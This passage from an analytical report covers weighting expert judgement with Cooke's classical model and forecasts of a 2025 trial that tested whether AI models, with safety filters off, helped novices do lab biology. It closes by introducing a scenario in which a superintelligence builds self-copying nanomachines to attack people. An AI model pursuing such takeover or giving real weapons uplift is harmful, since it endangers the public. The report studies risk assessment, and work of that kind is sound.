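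Organisers could also write down what practitioners tell them and add it to the briefing. Jackson and colleagues describe AutoElicit, in which experts explain what they know in ordinary language and a language model turns it into probability distributions. Its developers tested it on structured tasks such as clinical classification, but steps in a threat pathway are much vaguer. Organisers would still have to find and interview the practitioners, and the model would never receive anything they couldn't put into words.

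## Scoring experts and weighting their answers

Delphi and IDEA studies usually count every expert equally, including those who are confident and wrong. The best-known alternative is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Experts answer calibration questions as well as the target questions that the organisers want answered. Experts who do better on the calibration questions get more weight on the target questions.

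### The calibration score

For each question, an expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being below these numbers. Suppose an organiser asks chemists how many of 100 students in an earlier class made a usable seed crystal of alum. A chemist who answers 30, 50 and 70 thinks there is a 5% chance that fewer than 30 did and a 5% chance that more than 70 did.

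The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. Over many questions, the true values should fall into a well-calibrated expert's bands in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organiser works out the share of true values that actually fell into each band, s, and measures how far s is from p:

I(s, p) = Σ s ln(s / p)

The sum runs over the four bands, and an empty band adds nothing. I is zero when the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. With N questions, the calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2N·I. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

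Here are the results for two imaginary chemists who each answered ten calibration questions:

| | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | 2N·I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Cautious chemist | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| Confident chemist | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.6 | 0.014 |

For the cautious chemist, each of the two middle bands adds 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), so I is about 0.105. Multiplying by 20 gives 2.1. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 55% of the time, so there is little reason to doubt the chemist's calibration.

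For the confident chemist, the four terms are 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45), 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) and 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05). Their sum is about 0.531, which gives a test statistic of 10.6. Five of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained nine, which indicates overconfidence. A well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance only 1.4% of the time.

With ten questions nobody can score 1, because that would require 4.5 true values in each of the two middle bands. The highest possible score is 0.83, for counts of (1, 4, 4, 1), so the cautious chemist loses a little for never missing. The score also falls quickly as evidence of poor calibration builds up. If the confident chemist had the same share of true values in each band over 20 questions, the score would be about 0.0001. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise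 against comparing scores from different numbers of questions without an adjustment, or reading much into differences between scores that are both above about 0.05.

Most specialists don't reach even that level. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom scored below 0.05 on questions from their own fields.

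### Informativeness, weights and the cut-off

An expert could become well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organiser sets a full range of possible answers. This is usually the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, plus 10% at each end, but for percentages it can simply be 0 to 100. If r is the share of that range that each band takes up, informativeness is:

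Σ p ln(p / r)

Informativeness measures how much the expert's distribution differs from one that treats every value in the range as equally likely. If the cautious chemist answers 30, 50 and 70, the bands take up 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 of the range, and informativeness is 0.55. If the confident chemist answers 40, 50 and 60, informativeness is 1.15. The organiser averages each expert's informativeness over all the questions.

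An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times informativeness. If those answers are typical, the cautious chemist gets 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, and the confident chemist gets 0.014 × 1.15, or about 0.016. That gives the cautious chemist 95% of the total weight and the confident chemist 5%. The confident chemist's narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration, because calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands within a panel, while informativeness varies much less.

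The organiser then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the target question. Suppose the cautious chemist gives a 30% chance that fewer than 25 students will grow a good crystal, and the confident chemist gives a 10% chance. The weighted average is 29%, whereas equal weights would give 20%.

The model usually also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.05, the cautious chemist would decide the answer alone. In the "optimised" version of the model, the organiser tries several cut-offs, scores each combined distribution as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose distribution has the highest product of calibration and informativeness. In theory, a cut-off also removes any reward for bluffing, because over many questions experts can expect their best score by stating what they really believe.

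### Performance weights against equal weights

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Each panel had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 calibration questions. When Colson and Cooke scored both methods on the questions used to set the weights, performance weights had the higher product of calibration and informativeness in all but one study.

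That test is too easy because the weights were fitted to the same questions. Testing on the target questions would be better, but their answers rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke used cross-validation. They set the weights with 80% of a study's calibration questions, scored both methods on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten questions has 45 such splits. Performance weights did better on average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this one-sided would be about 0.001.

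On the held-out questions, the typical score with performance weights was only 1.4 times the score with equal weights, compared with 3.4 times in the easy test. Individual studies ranged from less than half the equal-weight score to more than seven times it.

Performance weights did better than equal weights because they gave narrower ranges. On the held-out questions they were less well calibrated but about twice as informative. When Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42, although their average calibration score was lower (0.43 against 0.54). Cooke and colleagues estimate that doubling informativeness roughly halves the width of a 90% range. Giving up some calibration for a narrower range is a good trade for someone who has to choose between options and finds the equal-weight range too wide to help. Someone who mainly wants to avoid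 surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

The gain also depends on having at least one good judge of uncertainty on the panel. In Colson and Cooke's data, performance weights scored 1.54 times as high as equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, but only 1.14 times when it wasn't. The number of experts or questions made little difference.

### Objections and replies

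Cooke helped write both of these reviews, so the strongest evidence for the method comes partly from its inventor. But the data are public, and critics have used them too.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that some comparisons used the same formula and the same questions both to set the weights and to judge the results. Cross-validation fixes only the reuse of questions.

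Measuring how close the combined median came to the truth avoids the formula. Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) made about 75 million held-out predictions from the earlier studies, and the performance-weighted median was closer than the equal-weighted one in 74% of them. That percentage doesn't show how much closer it was. On the calibration questions in their 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging experts' middle estimates typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as combining their distributions with performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining them with equal weights. Errors with equal weights were therefore only about 13% larger than with performance weights. Most of the improvement over averaging middle estimates came from combining whole distributions, which doesn't require calibration questions.

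Performance weights may overfit the calibration questions and do poorly on new ones. Clemen (2008) first tested this by removing one calibration question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng later found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies but not across a set of 40.

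Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because removing a result shifts weight towards whoever predicted it worst. In their example, one expert puts a coin's chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and the combined estimate is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who expects heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined chance of heads rises to 68%. The analyst then tests this estimate, which gives tails only a 32% chance, on the removed tail.

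Optimising the cut-off can also overfit the calibration questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts with 20 calibration questions and tested them on 40 new questions. Without a cut-off, the classical model's errors were 16–19% lower than with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, they ranged from 6% lower to 1% higher, and nearly all the weight went to one or two experts. Simulated experts are simpler than real ones, but the result suggests that optimising the cut-off can discard useful opinions.

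An expert's weight can depend on just a few calibration questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, that weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method but not the particular weights in any one study.

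In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they applied the model to the Great Barrier Reef study. The best participant scored 0.53 on its 13 questions, rather than the maximum possible 0.93, only because one extra true value fell outside their ranges. In the eight reef groups, optimised performance weights raised the median product of calibration and informativeness from 0.41 to between 0.50 and 0.60, again by narrowing the ranges. However, the researchers scored the groups on the same questions they had used to set the weights, and they stress that improvement isn't guaranteed.

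Hanea and Nane defend giving some experts no weight. Those experts' answers still help set the range of possible values, and they show how the result would have changed if the top-scoring expert had been unavailable.

On most panels, some experts seem to be consistently better than others, although Hanea and colleagues report that opponents of performance weights consider such lasting differences too hard to measure. Cooke and colleagues tested for these differences by shuffling the answers to each question among a panel's members, 1,000 times for each of 49 studies. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 42 of the studies, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than the median shuffled panel's, as one would expect if the same people kept giving bad answers. Luck could still explain the differences in perhaps a fifth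 of the panels.

The calibration score treats questions as independent, but one surprise can affect many answers. Calleo examined a study of political violence whose questions included the number of terrorist attacks in each of eight regions in 2016. An unexpected worldwide surge would have made a careful expert wrong about most regions at once. Calleo estimated that the study's 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. In simulations with 20 strongly related questions, about 25% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only about 5% should have.

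Questions about AI could easily have this problem. If an organiser asked experts to predict the scores of ten new AI systems and progress had suddenly sped up, every expert might guess too low on all ten. The results would look like ten separate mistakes, although the experts had misjudged only the pace of progress.

### Whether accuracy carries over

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the target questions. Cross-validation uses some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, so it supports this assumption only where the target questions are like the calibration questions. For an AI threat pathway, the calibration questions might concern routine laboratory or security work, while the target question concerns a step that nobody has completed.

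Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect real knowledge of a subject. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning* describes an experiment by Cooke and Goossens in which teachers at a technical training institution had better calibration and informativeness scores than their students on technical questions. But this shows only that people who know a subject do better on questions about it.

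Other evidence suggests that skill may not transfer even within a subject. Hanea and Nane cite two studies that asked the same experts to estimate quantities and judge how strongly those quantities depended on each other. Experts who were better at one task tended to be worse at the other. Hanea and Nane therefore want calibration questions in exactly the same format as the target questions. They also say that nobody yet knows how well experts can extend their knowledge to neighbouring subjects.

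This is a problem for threat pathways, where the target is often a probability. The classical model works best with measurable quantities, such as the number of students who grow a good crystal. For a single event, such as whether one particular group will succeed, Hanea, Hemming and Nane recommend using only the expert's best estimate in later calculations (*Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, 2021). Cooke proposed a version of the model for such events, but it needs many more calibration questions and few studies have used it.

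Ten or twenty calibration questions also can't test estimates of very small probabilities. An expert who gives a step a 1-in-1,000 chance may have well-calibrated 90% ranges and still be wrong by a factor of 100. The questions wouldn't reveal the error, because none of them involved events that rare.

### Calibration questions for a step nobody has completed

Organisers can choose calibration questions from the target's own subject or from a neighbouring one. The answers may be due soon, or they may already exist without the experts knowing them. Hanea and Nane rank the combinations:

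| | Answer due soon | Answer already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Neighbouring subject | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

Answers that are due soon are useful because nobody can look them up or remember them. An organiser who wants to know what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030 could ask experts to estimate recent figures that an official report will publish next month. An experiment that is already running also works if its results will arrive in time. The reef study used monitoring surveys that had not yet taken place.

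More often, organisers use unpublished or little-known data. Before a study of food-borne illness, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, but 48 experts' middle estimates averaged 533. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) covered something closer to an untried step, because Britain had not yet left the European Union. Its facilitator wrote calibration questions about past changes in food prices, which tested the experts' understanding of the market but not of Brexit.

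A study of oyster disease came closer still. The organisers wanted to know how a parasite would affect a species of oyster in which it had only just appeared, so they had no data on the pairing. They asked instead about the same parasite in another oyster, and about a related parasite in the same oyster. These questions covered both the parasite and the oyster, but an expert could understand each and still misjudge how one would affect the other.

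The same gap exists when nobody has completed a step in a threat pathway. Practitioners can answer questions about similar legitimate work, but the step may be uncompleted because it differs from that work in an important way. Cooke and colleagues suggest describing the target as an experiment that would be possible in principle, then looking for similar measurements that someone has made but not published. This helps most when the missing experiment is merely expensive or slow, and less when experts disagree about whether the step is possible at all.

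The right calibration questions also depend on what "feasible" means. Data on how often skilled laboratories succeed can test a practitioner's judgment of skilled teams, but not of novices or of AI's effect on novices. Lorenz and Fritz's hidden benchmark scores tested only estimates of what AI systems can do. The laboratory trial of novices that superforecasters and biologists tried to predict is a closer match for questions about uplift. But one trial supplies only a few answers, all from the same participants and AI systems.

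Even questions about related work can give misleading scores. If organisers take the answers from journals, which mostly print successes, an expert who is too optimistic may look well calibrated. In a small field, the most experienced practitioners may also know the answers already, because they or their friends did the experiments. Specialists who help write the questions can't join the panel, which is a serious loss when only a handful of people have done the work.

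Calibration questions also take time, and experts may already have a heavy workload, as SaferAI's cybersecurity experts did. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 calibration questions for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions.

Where good calibration questions don't exist, equal weights are easier to defend than weights based on questions about another subject. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are probably better when every expert on a panel is poorly calibrated. Calibration questions are still useful to an organiser who plans to use equal weights. Hemming and colleagues think the method is useful mainly because it shows which combination of answers best represents the uncertainty, even if that is the equally weighted one. If a panel's combined 90% ranges contain only half of the known answers, readers have reason to doubt its ranges for the unknown answers too.

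## How well experimentalists predict, compared with others

Organisers can also use questions with known answers to compare one kind of expert with another. They ask bench scientists and other people to predict the result of the same experiment, then see whose predictions were closest. The only direct test so far for the kind of laboratory work that appears in AI threat pathways used a trial of novices in the summer of 2025.

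### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading AI models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

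Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five standard laboratory tasks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stated goal for each task, but no written method, no teacher and no way to ask anyone for help. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who checked the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

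Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core set, a difference that was not statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed which group had the higher completion rate. Hong and colleagues also calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core set, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

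Other measures slightly favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers also decided to pool the results for all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is therefore plausible, but a very large one is unlikely.

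### The forecasts

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each trial group would complete the core set. The table gives their median forecasts and the success rates the trial's planners assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The last column divides the forecast with AI by the forecast without it.

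| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | × 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | × 1.3 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | × 2.3 |
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | × 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | × 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated the novices, the virologists by far the most.

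The virologists' largest error concerned beginners, not AI. They expected 30% of the novices to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual share. But they expected AI to raise that figure by only a third, which is close to what Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis suggests. The superforecasters were nearly right about unaided novices but expected AI to double their success rate. In percentage points, the two groups expected almost the same gain from AI, ten points and eight. (These comparisons use the groups' medians, and individual forecasters may have expected larger or smaller gains.)

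The virologists did worst relative to the superforecasters on the question about unaided novices, where bench experience should have helped most. This counts against the argument that practitioners should judge steps because they have bench experience.

### How firm the ranking is

The groups were small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When the Institute compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.18 for the forecasts without AI and 0.065 for those with it. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups didn't really differ. When the Institute compared superforecasters with all the specialists, the p-values were 0.73 and 0.24.

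The 0.73 looks strange because the medians were 8% and 20%. The likely reason is that the Institute used t-tests, which compare means. A few superforecasters with very high forecasts could raise their group's mean without moving its median.

The Institute also ran a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the respondents to check whether the ranking changes. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, the biosecurity experts came next and the virologists had the highest. The ranking is therefore more likely than not to hold with similar respondents, but far from certain to.

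Another result makes chance a less likely explanation for the virologists' poor accuracy. The Institute scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. The most accurate fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If the groups had been equally accurate, these 15 people would have included about three virologists on average, and the chance of including none would have been about 1.5%. The Institute acknowledges that the choice of a fifth was arbitrary, though it also tried other thresholds.

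Chance in the trial itself matters less. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 15%, and four among 77 with a rate of about 1% to 13%. The superforecasters' forecast of 8% falls inside the first range, and their 16% falls just outside the second. The virologists' forecasts of 30% and 40% are well outside both ranges.

The bigger problem is that all 12 scored questions concerned a single trial, which had a low result. People who habitually give low numbers look skilful whenever the true number is low, so these questions can't distinguish good judgment from that habit. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at a hundredth of the biological experts' figure. If a third of the novices had completed the core set, the virologists would have come first. The Institute says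 the result may mean that forecasting skill is more useful than specialist knowledge for this kind of prediction, but that a single noisy result isn't enough to establish this.

### Why virologists may have overrated the novices

The trial's novices had no supervisor to correct them, unlike most of the beginners a virologist remembers. They also had to work out which equipment and materials they needed, whereas a student joining a laboratory can usually follow a method that already works there. A forecast of 30% might have been reasonable for supervised students. Survivorship bias and forgetting what it is like to be a beginner could have added to the error.

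Dropouts explain little of the gap. The organisers counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. But even if all nine successful participants were among the 128 who attended regularly, the success rate for regular attendees was only 7%.

Compounding may explain more of the error, because completing the core set meant succeeding at three tasks, and moderate errors about each one multiply. If the tasks were equally difficult, a forecast of 30% would imply a 67% chance of success at each, because 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 is about 0.3. The actual 6.6% would imply about 40% at each. A virologist who expected about two in three people to manage each task would have overestimated success by a factor of 1.7 for a single task and 4.5 for all three. The tasks were not equally difficult, but the effect is similar. This is also a reason to check whether experts who forecast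 several steps at once have multiplied their estimates for the individual steps.

The trial's planners also overestimated how many novices would succeed, even though they knew its design, had consulted experts and had tested the tasks on a small scale. They assumed success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. Hong and colleagues say the work proved considerably harder for novices than their preparation had suggested.

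The errors ran in both directions. On one task, unaided novices did much better than the organisers had expected. The organisers had thought novices would struggle because people traditionally learn that task from a mentor, so it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge. Practitioners may therefore overrate beginners on some steps and underrate them on others, so an organiser can't simply mark down every practitioner's estimate by the same amount.

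### What experts expected of AI

A virologist may understand why beginners fail and still not know what the newest AI model can do. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters tested knowledge of AI more directly. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. Of these experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 17% in laboratory biology alone and 24% in biosecurity alone. The share with laboratory expertise, about three-quarters, is unusually high for a study of AI risk.

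One question concerned the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT; Götting et al., 2025), a set of 322 written questions, many with images, about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%.

The Institute asked its panel when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test. The median respondent expected this only after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The Institute and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI models had probably also reached a second capability the panel had considered, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

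The published summaries do not show that superforecasters did any better than the experts here. Both groups expected the capabilities in question around 2030 or later. A habit of expecting slow change would have helped people predict the trial of novices, but it made their predictions about the test badly wrong.

The first study's panel underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult written test, while the second study's panel overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Although the panels were different, the same person could easily make both mistakes. Someone who has seen a model answer questions better than most virologists would naturally expect it to make a novice much more capable.

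Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why this didn't happen. Specialists write the benchmark questions in technical language, and the model only has to answer them. Novices have to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and recognise when the answer is mistaken. A virologist who tries out an AI model already knows what to ask, so even real experience with AI could lead them to overestimate its value to beginners.

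The participants' opinions show a similar gap between how much people imagined AI would help and how much its users felt it did. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

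Lack of manual skill was only one obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to make a decision at a computer before starting the practical work. The trial's original records credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

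The models had often given wrong advice about this decision, so some failures that looked like a lack of tacit knowledge were failures of the models. The 41% doesn't show how the other participants would have done with a workable plan, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the distinction between bad advice and missing tacit knowledge matters for forecasting, because better models can fix bad advice much faster than people can acquire manual skill.

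### How estimates of the overall risk moved

In the first survey, the median expert's estimate of the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the VCT. The superforecasters gave similar estimates. The experts considered 13 such capabilities, and some of the others raised their estimates by about as much. For example, the median was 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts complete a specified piece of laboratory work. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies had effective safeguards and the law required screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

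AI had met the VCT condition before the Institute surveyed its second panel. Under the earlier conditional forecast, the risk would then have been about 1.5%, but the second panel's median was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's figure without the condition. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the panels had different members and the second also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage. Some members of the second panel may also have been unaware of the test result.

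The condition itself may also have misled the first panel, who were asked to suppose that AI would match the top team by early 2026. An expert who didn't expect this until the 2030s had to imagine surprisingly rapid progress, and may have raised their risk estimate because of everything else such progress would bring. Once a fairly ordinary model had passed the test, the same score seemed less alarming. Experts judging how feasible a step would be with a hypothetical AI system, as in the malware pilot, could make the same mistake.

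In the second survey, the 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately had a median estimate of 0.18% for the overall risk, against 0.3% for the whole panel. This difference is small compared with the spread of the panel's estimates, the middle half of which ran from 0.005% to 1%.

Three months later, the Institute told respondents the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate respondents, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

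These changes are small for people who had overestimated the AI group's success rate by a factor of five, but they can still be reasonable. The trial measured what novices could do with the AI models of 2025, whereas the forecast was for 2028 and covered accidents as well as deliberate attacks by anyone, skilled or not. The novices' poor performance is weak evidence about the risk from accidents in professional laboratories.

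The estimates also moved closer together in the second round. The Institute thinks the new information helped to build consensus. But respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of the agreement may have been herding.

Respondents did think a future trial could matter. The Institute asked them to suppose that in a repeat with newer models, 25% of the AI group completed the core set and only 5% of the internet group did. The median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, and to 1.3% if 50% of the AI group succeeded. A fivefold difference in completion rates roughly doubled the estimated risk, which suggests that respondents saw novices' laboratory skill as one barrier among several.

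### Newer models

After learning the result, the panel also predicted what repeats of the trial would find. The median forecast for the AI group was a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given how wrong the same people had been a few months before. The panelists may have anchored on the 5.2% they had just seen.

These forecasts may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make the consequential mistakes seen in the 2025 conversations, and cope better with badly written questions. They think trials of newer models could find a larger benefit, but in November 2026 they still described such trials as future studies. The evidence on newer models therefore comes mostly from written tests, work at a computer and companies' own assessments.

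Novices gain much more from AI on computer tasks than on hands-on work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely at a computer. The review adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, the trial may have tested the people AI helps least.

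Models now outperform experts with doctorates on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute. The same kind of evidence led people to expect too much of AI in 2025. It shows that the models' advice has improved, but not how well a beginner can act on it.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September, Anthropic judges with some uncertainty that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This judgment is a decision about which safeguards to apply, not a measured success rate, and a cautious company might reasonably make it before any trial had found a significant effect.

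That judgment also depends on small panels. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of it on the forum LessWrong, says the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The critique recommends that Anthropic recruit more experts. It also says that evaluations that need a lot of expert time may become impractical as models improve faster.

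Trials have the same difficulty. One of the people who ran the Active Site trial writes in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out while it was under way. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what results from the faster written tests mean. It also recommends recording predictions in advance, because these showed how surprising the 2025 result was.

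More trials are needed to tell whether superforecasters are generally better at these predictions or were just well suited to predicting one disappointing result. A repeat in which AI helped a great deal would be a harder test for them.

### Scientists predicting other experiments

Specialists in other fields have also often been too optimistic when asked to predict experimental results. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked cancer researchers to predict the results of the first six repeats in a project that was repeating well-known laboratory studies of cancer. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect, and a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as in the original.

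Results were available for five of the six studies, and none met either criterion. Answering 50% every time would have been more accurate on the first question than the average researcher was. More highly cited researchers were more accurate, but those with more expertise in the specific topic were less accurate.

That last finding resembles the virologists' result. Specialists may trust published findings in their own area too much, or underestimate how hard it is for another laboratory to repeat the work. But five studies are a small sample, and because all five failed, any pessimist would have scored well. The researchers were also assessing trained scientists, not novices, and had to judge whether the original finding was true as well as whether a team could do the work.

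DellaVigna and Pope (2018) ran a larger test in *Predicting Experimental Results*, this time in behavioural economics. About 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, under 18 schemes for paying or motivating them. The researchers showed 208 academic experts the results of three schemes and asked them to predict how many points workers would score under the other 15.

The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual experts' forecasts. Experts predicted the scores more accurately than non-experts, such as students and online workers, but were no better at ranking the schemes by effectiveness. Experts with more citations, a higher academic rank or greater familiarity with the setting were no more accurate than other experts. Some non-experts were unusually good forecasters, and the researchers could partly identify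 them from the effort they put in and their accuracy on another question.

The task was simple enough for every worker to do, so the experts were predicting how hard people would try. A step in a threat pathway is different because most people who attempt it may fail. Still, both studies found that people more familiar with a topic were no better at predicting its experiments, which matters for choosing a panel. In the economics study, averaging the forecasts helped far more than finding the most distinguished expert, much as it did in the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran.

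Forecasters also often seem to be too optimistic about interventions. Hong and colleagues cite DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), who found that forecasters on average overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments. Someone who knew this but nothing about virology would have had a reason to lower their forecast for the AI group. Such general knowledge of how studies turn out may be part of what superforecasters contribute.

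A bench scientist's knowledge can be valuable even if their probability estimates are poor. In principle, a virologist could explain what beginners find difficult, an AI researcher could say what the model can do, and a skilled forecaster could turn both into a probability. The Institute's studies don't test this division of labour, because each person made their own forecast, and they don't show whether the virologists' reasons would have improved the superforecasters' answers.

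### Experimentalists and theorists

None of these studies compares experimentalists with theorists. Superforecasters are generalists who may know only what they read about virology for the question. The biosecurity experts are closer to theorists, and they predicted the trial better than the virologists did, but they may well have worked in laboratories too. In the Institute's earlier survey, most experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and only eight reported it in laboratory biology alone.

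Few published studies appear to score experimentalists and theorists on the same questions. Climate science has both field scientists and modellers, and researchers have surveyed its experts many times. But the important questions are usually about conditions decades ahead, such as sea level in 2050 or 2100, so nobody can yet say which group is right when they disagree.

The ice-sheet study that Cooke and colleagues analysed included questions with known answers, but comparing two halves of its 20-person panel would be at least as fragile as comparing the virologists with the superforecasters. The energy studies that Nemet and colleagues pooled had many more experts, but they compared the confidence and optimism of academics and people in industry, not their accuracy.

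Many scientists also do both theory and experiment, or move from one to the other, so it is hard to sort them into separate groups. The sharpest disagreements between theorists and experimentalists, such as the one over building diamond atom by atom, tend to be about work that nobody has completed, so there are no results to score either side's predictions against.

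## A case from nanotechnology: building diamond atom by atom

In some scenarios of AI takeover, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) builds microscopic machines that copy themselves and attack people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called such machines "diamondoid bacteria". In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal traced the phrase to a 2021 tweet by Yudkowsky. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a family of cage-shaped molecules with the structure of diamond, but some nanotechnologists apply it to any very strong, stiff material. The machines wouldn't be actual bacteria, and nobody has built anything like them.

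The best-developed proposal for such machines begins with placing carbon atoms on a diamond surface, one or two at a time. Theorists and experimentalists have argued about that step for more than twenty years, and one publicly funded team tried to carry it out.

### Placing atoms with a tool

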